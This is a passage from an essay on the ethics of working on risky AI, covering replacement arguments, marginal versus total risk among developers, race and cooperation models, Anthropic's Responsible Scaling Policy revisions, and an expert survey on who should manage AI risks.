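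Glover answered that someone who does a hundredth of what it takes to cause a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm. Derek Parfit gave another version of the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each used to turn the dial on their own victim's machine a thousand times, in steps too small for the victim to feel. Now each presses a button that turns all thousand machines up by one step. The victims end up in the same agony, though no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

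These examples are convincing against the idea that unnoticeable harms don't count, but less useful against the replacement argument. A bandit who stays at home leaves one more bean in every bowl, but the villagers are no better fed if another bandit is waiting outside the village to take his place. Parfit's principle can still explain why it is wrong to go, since a bandit who goes joins in a set of acts that starves people, but it gives a bandit who stays at home no reason to think he has helped the villagers. Glover looked for such a reason partly in side effects, such as the influence of one person's conduct on others.

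### A small chance of a very large effect

Shelly Kagan offered a different reply in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate whenever he has sold 25. Only one customer in 25 affects how many chickens the farm raises, by triggering an order for 25 more, and a customer can't tell whether she is that one. Her purchase has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, which is an average of one chicken. Kagan thought cases like Parfit's work the same way. If we kept asking a victim whether he was in more pain than at the start, his answer would have to change at some setting of the dial, and one of the torturers would have triggered that change.

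Mark Budolfson objected that real supply chains have buffers. A shop that regularly throws away unsold chickens may order the same number whether or not one customer stops buying, so a customer who knows this cannot assume that her chance of triggering an order is 1 in 25. It could be far smaller, which would also make the average effect of her choice smaller.

The researcher's decision shows how much depends on this. Suppose a company wants to build a system that has a 1% chance of killing a million people, which is 10,000 deaths on average. It needs 20 researchers, and only 100 people are qualified. Each of the other 99 decides independently whether they would join. Her refusal stops the project only if exactly 19 of them are willing. If fewer are, the project fails even with her, and if more are, the company can do without her. When each of the others would join with probability p, the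 chance that exactly 19 would is

C(99, 19) × p¹⁹ × (1 − p)⁸⁰

where C(99, 19) is the number of ways to pick 19 people out of 99. Multiplying this by 10,000 gives the number of deaths that her refusal prevents on average.

| Chance that each of the others would join | Chance that her refusal stops the project | Deaths prevented on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.9% | 990 |
| 30% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 40% | 1 in 190,000 | 0.05 |
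| 50% | 1 in 6 billion | 0.000002 |

If about 20 of the others are willing to fill the 20 posts, she has every reason to refuse. If about 50 are willing, Budolfson is right and her chance of mattering is negligible. If about 40 are willing, most of us would call her replaceable, and she has only one chance in 190,000 of stopping the project. But her refusal would still save 0.05 lives on average, which is as good as a one-in-twenty chance of saving somebody's life, and few people would openly trade that for a better salary. So a buffer large enough to justify ignoring one person's effect on chickens may not be large enough when the risk is a catastrophe.

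The figures in the table also hold only if she knows how willing the others are. If she thinks that any number of them from 0 to 99 is equally likely to be willing, there is a 1% chance that the number is exactly 19, and her refusal prevents 100 deaths on average. Even if she is 99% sure that half of them would join, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all the possible numbers, her refusal prevents about one death on average. She can dismiss her influence only if she is extremely confident about what other people will do, and the participants in the mouse experiment were not good at guessing that.

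But the calculation covers only one company. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would build the same system, every figure in the last column falls to a tenth of its value, and if the rival is certain to build it, every figure falls to zero. Kagan's reply depends on refusal having some chance of making a difference, so it gives no reason to refuse when the rival is certain to go ahead.

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it, so she thinks it is a mistake to look for a difference. The result must still be open, meaning that it could come about partly through acts of this kind and could also fail to come about because there are too few of them. A refusal can therefore help to stop a project while it is undecided whether enough people will refuse, but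 it is superfluous once enough of them have. This fits how people talk about voting or giving blood. But the argument won't persuade someone who cares only about results and has worked out that the result does not depend on her. It also doesn't help if the company has already filled every post.

### Why a replacement is rarely a perfect one

A replacement is usually not as good as the person who refused and usually cannot start at once, although this section has so far assumed both. Suppose a company takes three months to fill a researcher's post, and her replacement does 90% as much work as she would have. Over three years, the company loses three months of her work plus a tenth of the remaining 33 months. The total is 6.3 months, or more than a sixth of what she would have contributed.

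For the project as a whole, this may still be very little. If 500 equally useful people are working on it, they can make up 6.3 months of one person's work by each working about two extra hours. Her refusal matters more if she is one of three people who know how to solve a problem that is holding up everyone else. The argument is therefore strongest for someone with common skills on a large team and weakest for the kind of person companies compete to hire.

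When a woman refuses a job and the company hires a replacement from a rival, the rival has a vacancy to fill. The rival then hires from another employer, and so on until the last employer in the chain either recruits someone from outside the field or leaves the job unfilled. Where skilled people are scarce, her refusal may therefore leave a job unfilled at another company, where she won't see the effect. If the replacement would otherwise have worked on making AI safe, her refusal also takes someone away from that work, and she won't see that either.

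Her choice can also influence her colleagues. When people in the charity experiment took turns, about 32% took the money while the donation was intact, compared with about 95% of those who knew that someone had already destroyed it. Each refusal left the next person with a decision that could still matter. But only two of the 17 groups in which the first person refused the money saved their donation. In the second round, after people had seen how the first round ended, the share of first movers who took the money rose from 43% to 77%.

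In a real company, colleagues can learn from a person's reasons as well as her choice. If she explains what she found in the test results, she shares the kind of private observation that stays hidden in an information cascade. Someone who leaves quietly "to pursue other interests" gives up most of this influence.

The person who replaces someone who refuses may also be more reckless. In 2016, Members of Parliament wanted Britain to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then in the government, replied that other Western countries would happily supply the weapons with nothing like the same scruples, as Falk and colleagues recount. If he was right, suspending sales would have done harm. A careful researcher can likewise argue that her company is safer if she stays.

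She may be right, but this version of the argument deserves more suspicion because it makes taking the job a good deed rather than a regrettable necessity. In Grace's thin-ice example, the runners each thought they could sprint more carefully than Bob. Someone who relies on this argument should be able to say what she would do differently from her replacement and whether her employer would let her. If she is there to object to dangerous work, she should decide in advance what would make her object.

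### Taking part when refusal would change nothing

Even if replacement is perfect, so that the same thing will happen whatever she does, the conclusion "so I may as well take part" doesn't follow unless the only thing wrong with taking part is its effect on the outcome.

People can be responsible for harm that their refusal would not have prevented, and murder is the clearest example. If one gunman shoots a man while a second stands ready to do it if the first refuses, the first gunman still killed him, even though the man would have died either way. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for hiding losses as finance chief of the energy company Enron, said the company would just have found another finance chief if he had refused. But he rejected this as an excuse. In words quoted by Falk and colleagues, he said it would be like saying that murder is fine "because if I didn't do it someone else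 would have".

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, a chemist with a young family, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research much more enthusiastically. Anyone who judges acts purely by their consequences must apparently tell George to take it. Williams thought this left out something essential, that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, as distinct from what other people do.

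A critic can answer that George is keeping his hands clean at the expense of the people those weapons may kill. This has force in his case because his refusal speeds up the research. It has much less force where the replacement would do exactly the same work. Then nobody else is worse off if George stays out, and even a modest objection to building such weapons is enough reason to refuse. The usual reply is that he loses the salary, which is true but changes the argument from "my refusal achieves nothing" to "my refusal costs me something". Whether €10 or a career is enough to justify taking part depends on how bad the work is.

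People who help develop a dangerous technology usually contribute to a risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would say no. If he jumped without asking, they would hardly be satisfied to hear that every other driver in the city would have done the same. They would still have a complaint against him, because he gambled with their lives for a small benefit.

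It is less clear who would have to consent when a risk falls on the whole world. Häggström concedes that giving every person a veto would stop any large project that affects many people, including the ones that have made the world rich. He thinks that AI companies instead need democratic consent, through elections in which well-informed voters directly consider this risk. On that view, a researcher would not wrong anyone merely by doing risky work, but she would if the public had never had the chance to accept or reject the risk. Other researchers' willingness to do the work would not give the public that chance.

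### What experts owe

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2009 that scientists have the same duty as everybody else to consider the foreseeable effects of their work, intended or not. This duty demands more of experts because they can foresee harms that others can't. A cleaner at an AI company who has never heard that its product might be dangerous has done nothing wrong. A researcher who had never heard this would be negligent, because she ought to have known. If she did know and went ahead without good reason, she would be reckless.

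By that standard, people in AI make their position harder to defend by being frank about the risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, bridge engineers generally aim for less than one chance in 100,000 of serious structural failure over fifty years. The figures are not directly comparable, since engineers calculate theirs and Amodei's is a guess. But an expert who thinks his guess is roughly right cannot claim ignorance of the risk, and one who thinks it is far too high is among the few people who could show why.

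Experts do not owe more than others in every respect. But even where the replacement argument is sound, it applies only to refusing to work and does not excuse an expert for failing to raise the alarm. Its defenders will say that a replaceable expert has no influence, and it seems wrong to hold someone responsible for what she cannot influence. Yet she can still explain the danger to officials, insist on a test, write down her objection, or tell the public what she knows. Someone else would do her job if she left, but might not raise these concerns.

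Expertise can also be a reason to stay, at least for a time, because someone who leaves a laboratory on principle soon no longer knows what is happening inside it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany was building an atomic bomb, and left near the end of 1944 after learning that it was not. His departure did not stop the American bomb, but he spent much of the next half-century bringing scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to reduce the nuclear danger, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for this work. Nobody can say how much of that influence he owed to having resigned, but a calculation of how quickly the project could replace him would be unlikely to capture it.

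How much an expert owes should also depend on her position. A junior researcher with a family and a visa tied to her job takes a larger personal risk by refusing than a senior one with savings and a famous name, and has less chance of changing anything. The senior researcher is also harder to replace. Company leaders therefore have the weakest claim to the replacement argument. They also make it on behalf of the whole company when they ask how much risk their product adds to what their rivals already create.

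## How much one developer's restraint changes the total risk

A company's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what its rivals already create. This can be far smaller than the full risk from its product, so a company that judges itself by marginal risk may go ahead with a product it would otherwise have to call too dangerous. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the risks from several companies combine and on what the others do when one stops.

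### Adding up the risks

Suppose n developers each have some chance of causing a disaster, p₁ for the first, p₂ for the second, and so on. If these risks are independent, the world escapes only if every developer avoids a disaster. The total risk is therefore

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one stops, the total falls to 7.8%. The drop is slightly less than 2 percentage points because, in a few of the cases where that developer would have caused a disaster, another would have caused one too.

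When some developers are more careful than others, the effect of one developer's restraint on the total risk depends heavily on which developer it is. If one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the other four have a 1% chance each, restraint by the first can reduce the total risk far more than restraint by any one of the others.

| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All five carry on as before | 13.5% |
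| One careful developer stops | 12.7% |
| The careless developer cuts its risk to 1% | 4.9% |
| The careless developer stops | 3.9% |

A careful developer removes little risk by stopping, because it was adding little. It would reduce the total risk about ten times as much by getting the careless developer to match its standards. This is a real argument for staying and using its influence, although most companies probably think they are the careful one, like the runners in Grace's thin-ice analogy.

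Suppose a careful developer stops, and its staff and customers move to the careless one, which grows faster and takes more chances. If the careless developer's risk rises from 10% to 11%, the total becomes 13.6%, slightly more than before anyone stopped. Suppose instead that the careful developer stays and persuades the careless one to cut its risk from 10% to 9%. The total is then 12.6%, slightly less than if the careful developer had stopped and the careless one's risk had stayed at 10%. So changing the careless developer's risk by one point affects the total about as much as eliminating the careful developer's risk.

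The risks may also be correlated. AI developers use similar methods, so if one has overlooked a danger, the others may have overlooked it too. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the method they all use is fatally flawed, and otherwise everyone is safe. The total risk is then 2% whether five developers use the method or only one does, so a developer that stops alone does not reduce it.

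In a milder case, the shared method has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and each of the five developers has a separate 1% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99⁵, or 5.9%, and it falls to 4.9% if one developer stops. That reduction is about half what it was when the risks were independent. The total would also fall to 4.9% if one developer found the shared flaw and everyone fixed it. In the extreme case, a warning would remove the whole risk, provided that the others acted on it. The more risk developers share, the more one of them can reduce the total by warning the others, relative to stopping.

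### The unilateralist's curse

A large number of independent actors can be dangerous even if none of them is careless or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who care only about the common good, each of whom could take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Each person decides for herself whether the step would do more good than harm.

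Suppose publishing a result would do harm, and each person who could publish it has a 10% chance of misjudging this. If only one person can publish, the chance of publication is 10%. If ten people can, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Even if nine of them see the danger, the most optimistic person effectively decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

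The name "unilateralist's curse" resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, a comparison that Armstrong (2016) develops in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. The highest bidder is often someone who has overestimated what the item is worth, so winning is a reason for bidders to suspect they paid too much. Similarly, a person about to do something that many others could have done should ask why they haven't. He Jiankui was in this position, since many laboratories could have edited an embryo and nearly all had chosen not to.

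Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone against the judgement of their peers. If the ten people voted and published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of publication would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. But a vote can block a good idea that most people misjudge. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has a better record than the theory suggests, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

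The principle is most convincing for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a virus sequence. The curse is a weak excuse for keeping quiet about a danger. Ten potential whistle-blowers are more likely than one to raise a false alarm, but people can investigate an alarm and dismiss it.

### A race between teams

People in the unilateralist's curse have no reason to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added one with a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

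1. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
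4. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high μ means that winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams then have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains ε × se/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, and this costs it ε/n on average. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

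se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if this is 1 or more. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the safety level. When μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less reason to worry about the safety of an AI they probably won't build.

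In another version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams can then be careful and still have a good chance of winning, while weak teams skimp on safety to have any chance.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. It would rather lose if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, that is, if s is at most Δ/e. This is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The leader can be completely safe if its lead is long, but it takes almost no precautions if a rival is just behind.

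Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of a disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information usually make a disaster more likely in this model. But extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With the relative importance of skill (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

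Knowing more is dangerous for the racing teams because they learn how close their rivals are. The laboratories in the information cascade, by contrast, would have made far fewer mistakes if they had shared their test results, which were evidence of danger. A developer could publish the hazards it finds without disclosing its progress, but in practice the two are hard to separate. A test showing that a model can help design a weapon also shows how capable the model is.

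In the race model, a team that withdraws also changes how the others behave. If one of five teams leaves when none knows anyone's capability (with μ at 2 and e at 1), the chance of a disaster falls from 60% to 50%, because each remaining team has a better chance of winning and so takes more care. In reality, a rival might instead rush to fill the gap. The model doesn't show which response is more likely, and its percentages are not forecasts. Unlike the teams in the model, real developers can make money from second place, may never reach a finishing line, and do not know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds.

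### When developers have a reason to cooperate

Three researchers then at OpenAI examined what would make such a race easier to escape. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe a company as cooperating if it invests enough in making its systems safe and beneficial. It can still compete with its rivals in every other way. How well it does depends on what its rival chooses:

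| | Rival cooperates | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | a | b |
| Company does not | c | d |

If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

For example, suppose a is 10, b is 0, c is 8 and d is 4. The company does best when both cooperate and worst when it alone is careful. It should cooperate only if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one of the letters.

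| Factor | Change in the example | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises above 67% | Each company can check the other's safety work |
| Shared upside | a rises from 10 to 12 | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises from 0 to 2 | A careful company keeps its customers even if it is slower |
| Low advantage | c falls from 8 to 6 | A regulator fines companies that cut corners |
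| Shared downside | d falls from 4 to 2 | Courts make careless companies pay for accidents |

Any one of the last four changes would lower the confidence the company needs from 67% to 50%.

But if c were 12, the company would do better not to cooperate, whatever its rival did. Even complete trust would not help, because a company sure of its rival's caution would take advantage of it. Someone would first have to change the payoffs, for instance through fines. So the most important question about a real race is whether a company gains more by being the only careless one than by being careful along with its rivals. Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leaders are close, since a small shortcut may then decide who comes first, and the race model gives the same result.

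They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, do not keep lowering their safety standards to get there first. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of the harm they do. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators that ignore it.

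Askell and colleagues admit they are analysing a pessimistic case. Companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, and if that happens in AI, there is less reason to rush. They also treat carelessness as a choice, whereas a company may neglect safety without realising it. Showing such a company the danger would do more to change its behaviour than raising fines.

### How safety work can lead to more dangerous products

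Even without a rival, a developer may respond to better safety by building something more dangerous, just as some drivers go faster once they have seat belts. Economists call this risk compensation, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that it had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety. Similarly, training AI models on people's ratings of their answers made the models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

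A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. A company chooses how capable a system to build, C, and other people's safety research has already fixed S, the level of safety. The chance of avoiding a disaster is exp(−C/S), where exp is the exponential function, so it falls as capability rises and improves with safety. The company values a disaster at 0, life without the system at 1, and life with it at 1 + C. It therefore wants to make this as large as possible:

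(1 + C) × exp(−C/S)

Increasing C raises the first part at a proportional rate of 1/(1 + C) and lowers the second at a proportional rate of 1/S. The company stops increasing C when the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − 1.

| Safety, S | Capability the company chooses, C | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% |

If the company had kept capability (C) at 1 while safety rose from 2 to 4, the chance of a disaster would have fallen from 39% to 22%. Instead, it builds a more capable system and the chance rises to 53%. The company is still better off by its own standards, because it considers the added capability worth the extra risk.

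The effect is this extreme because the company in the model can always gain from more capability. If it had nothing to gain beyond a capability of 3, the chance of a disaster would fall to 26% when S was 10 and to 10% when S was 30. In that case, safety work would first increase the danger and later reduce it. Aviation probably followed this pattern. Few people would have boarded aircraft as unreliable as the first ones, so early improvements led to more flights and more crashes, while later improvements made each flight very safe.

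Nobody has measured how much this happens in AI, and the model does not show that safety research is harmful. It does give a reason to set a fixed limit on risk. A company that must keep the chance of a disaster below such a limit can use better safety to build a more capable system, but only while it stays under the limit. If it has promised only to be no worse than its rivals, the limit can rise as they take more risks.

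### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2026, Anthropic moved from a fixed standard towards a relative one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk that dates from September 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to safeguards that would reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, and to pausing if those safeguards were not ready.

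Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its main reason is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

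GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to avoid that conclusion. This is a serious problem with strict promises, and it would exist even if the company had no rivals.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader noted that an earlier statement about such commitments had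 promised delays "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless others carry on".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps two commitments to delay, both for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. But neither commitment applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless, as in the weakest-link game, where each player matches the least careful of the others.

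Anthropic can still pause in that situation, and says it would strongly consider it. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, and in November it delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pauses have therefore not ended with the loss of the pledge, but others can rely on them less now that they are optional.

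The July version also sets rules for arguments about marginal risk, which it defines as arguments that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its published risk report. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits Anthropic expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total.

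### The dispute over marginal risk

Some critics think a developer cannot justify the risk it creates by pointing to the risk others already create. Suppose a laboratory handles viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. Nobody would let it carry on because another laboratory was just as careless. The critics also point out that there are only about three to ten frontier AI developers, depending on the count. If they contribute roughly equally, each is responsible for between a tenth and a third of the total risk. Even a tenth is unacceptable when the total is a substantial chance of human extinction.

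A developer can keep its marginal risk low by always moving only slightly beyond its competitors, who can then do the same. If ten developers each add a 1% risk every month, together they add a risk of nearly 10% a month, even though no single step looks large.

One objection to the claim about shares starts from a case where each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe, and a safe one would prevent any dangerous one from following. With n developers, the chance of a catastrophe is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

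| Developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Chance of a catastrophe | Points added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72.0% | 72.0 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 |

The third developer adds 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total risk, because the other two would probably cause the catastrophe without it. The critics' calculation works better when the risks are small. If five developers each have a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, one of them can remove nearly a fifth of the total risk by stopping.

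But the reply also shows why developers shouldn't be judged only by their marginal risk. Each of the three can truthfully say that it adds just 2.9 points. Together the three companies create a risk of 89%, all of which would disappear if they all stopped, but their marginal contributions add up to less than 9 points, which leaves more than 80 points that no company counts as its own. This is the problem of many hands again, though here it comes from accurate arithmetic rather than from anyone misunderstanding their job. Even 2.9 points is a large addition to the risk of everyone dying. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to about 230 million deaths on average.

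The argument also depends heavily on the word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition. A company can treat its rivals' risks as unavoidable only if it cannot influence them. If every company assumes the others will go ahead, each will be right, partly because the others assume the same about it.

Anthropic's case is stronger if its presence makes other developers safer. Its chief executive argues along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as whether they build it. The total-risk formula supports him if a careful company can make a careless one even slightly safer, but counts against him if the careful company's progress makes its rivals hurry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to copy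 its good practices but also to race towards AI far more capable than people. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are inadequate.

Marginal risk measures what a company would achieve by stopping alone, as long as it includes the effect on the company's rivals. Anthropic's four requirements do not explicitly include an estimate of how rivals would respond if it stopped, although a prediction about that response was its main reason for dropping the pledge. The public is exposed to the total risk, so marginal risk is the wrong measure for deciding how much danger people should have to accept. Anthropic's own policy says that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant frontier developers and decided whether each one's safety argument was good enough.

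## Who is expected to manage the risks of AI

Anthropic would like third parties to oversee every frontier developer, but no one has yet appointed them. The bystander explanation is that people do nothing about a danger because they assume someone else is managing it, so it matters whether those involved know that this oversight is missing. For example, an engineer may say that the government should regulate AI while knowing that it doesn't.

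The researcher Stefan Schubert (2022) noted in *On bystander effects regarding AI risk* that people had cited the bystander effect to explain why society does not invest more in reducing the risks of advanced AI, and asked how much we should worry about it. One reason for caution about the idea is that it is often reasonable to expect others to act, for instance because they are better placed. Schubert made this point in a separate discussion, collected in *All of Stefan_Schubert's Comments + Replies*. He was replying to advice that members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can, should assume by default that nobody else will step up when something is missing. Another participant thought the advice was based on experience, since in practice others did not seem to step up.

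Airline passengers reasonably leave engine inspections to engineers and regulators, because those inspectors exist and can ground an aircraft. To show that people are wrong to leave AI safety to others, we would need to know whom they are leaving it to and whether those people are doing the work.

### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on who ought to act. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then change their own. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

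The experts considered 24 risks from a catalogue that sorted 1,725 documented dangers into groups. The 24 risks include discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, AI-assisted weapons, unemployment, developers racing each other carelessly, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. If companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%. The estimated chance of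 a catastrophe from careless racing fell from about 17% to 7%.

The experts then rated seven kinds of people and organisations from 1 to 5 on how responsible they were for dealing with each risk and how vulnerable they were to it. Governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 4 or 5 for responsibility, while members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3. For vulnerability, the public and the users of AI scored 4 or 5, developers scored 3 or 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data usually scored 2.

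Saeri and colleagues counted experts as agreeing only if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. By that strict standard, the experts often agreed about who had the most responsibility but seldom about who had a moderate amount. They also disagreed about whether governments or developers should come first. One expert wrote that governments had "extreme responsibility", even more than companies, while another compared developers to social media platforms and wanted them to bear most of the burden.

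People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates also mix unequal disasters, since a loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. And a single score for responsibility combined who ought to act, who is able to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Developers and governments might both score 5 because either could prevent the harm alone, or because both would have to act, so the scores don't show whether any one party's action would be decisive.

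Still, these experts think particular people are responsible for managing the risks and are not doing enough. They do not assume that developers and regulators are already doing this, or they would hardly have expected so much harm from carrying on as before.

Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation and medicines, as in AI, one group is exposed to a danger and another is responsible for managing it. In aviation and medicines, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible people a reason to protect everyone else. For AI, they find that such mechanisms are only beginning or do not exist. They worry that if many people share responsibility, no one will end up being held responsible, which they call an accountability sink. They also worry that developers and governments could fail together. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, and developers may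 then press governments for weaker rules.

That last possibility matters because each is supposed to back up the other. If the same commercial pressure can make both fail, neither is a reliable backup, as with the two inspectors who used the same list.

Opinion polls show that the public is worried about AI, but they give less evidence of whom it trusts to act. In a September 2026 poll described in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing too fast. In an exit poll at the November congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, though some of their anger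 was surely about electricity and water. According to AP, the public overwhelmingly wants the government to make human control of AI a priority, which suggests that few people think the problem is already being dealt with.

People who work on AI products are the most likely to be wrong about who is managing the risks. The evidence about them comes mainly from the earlier interviews with product managers and engineers, some of whom left it to other people to deal with questions about harm. A survey of AI staff would be more useful if it asked who they thought had already acted, rather than who ought to act, and then checked whether those people had.

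### What developers and governments did in 2026

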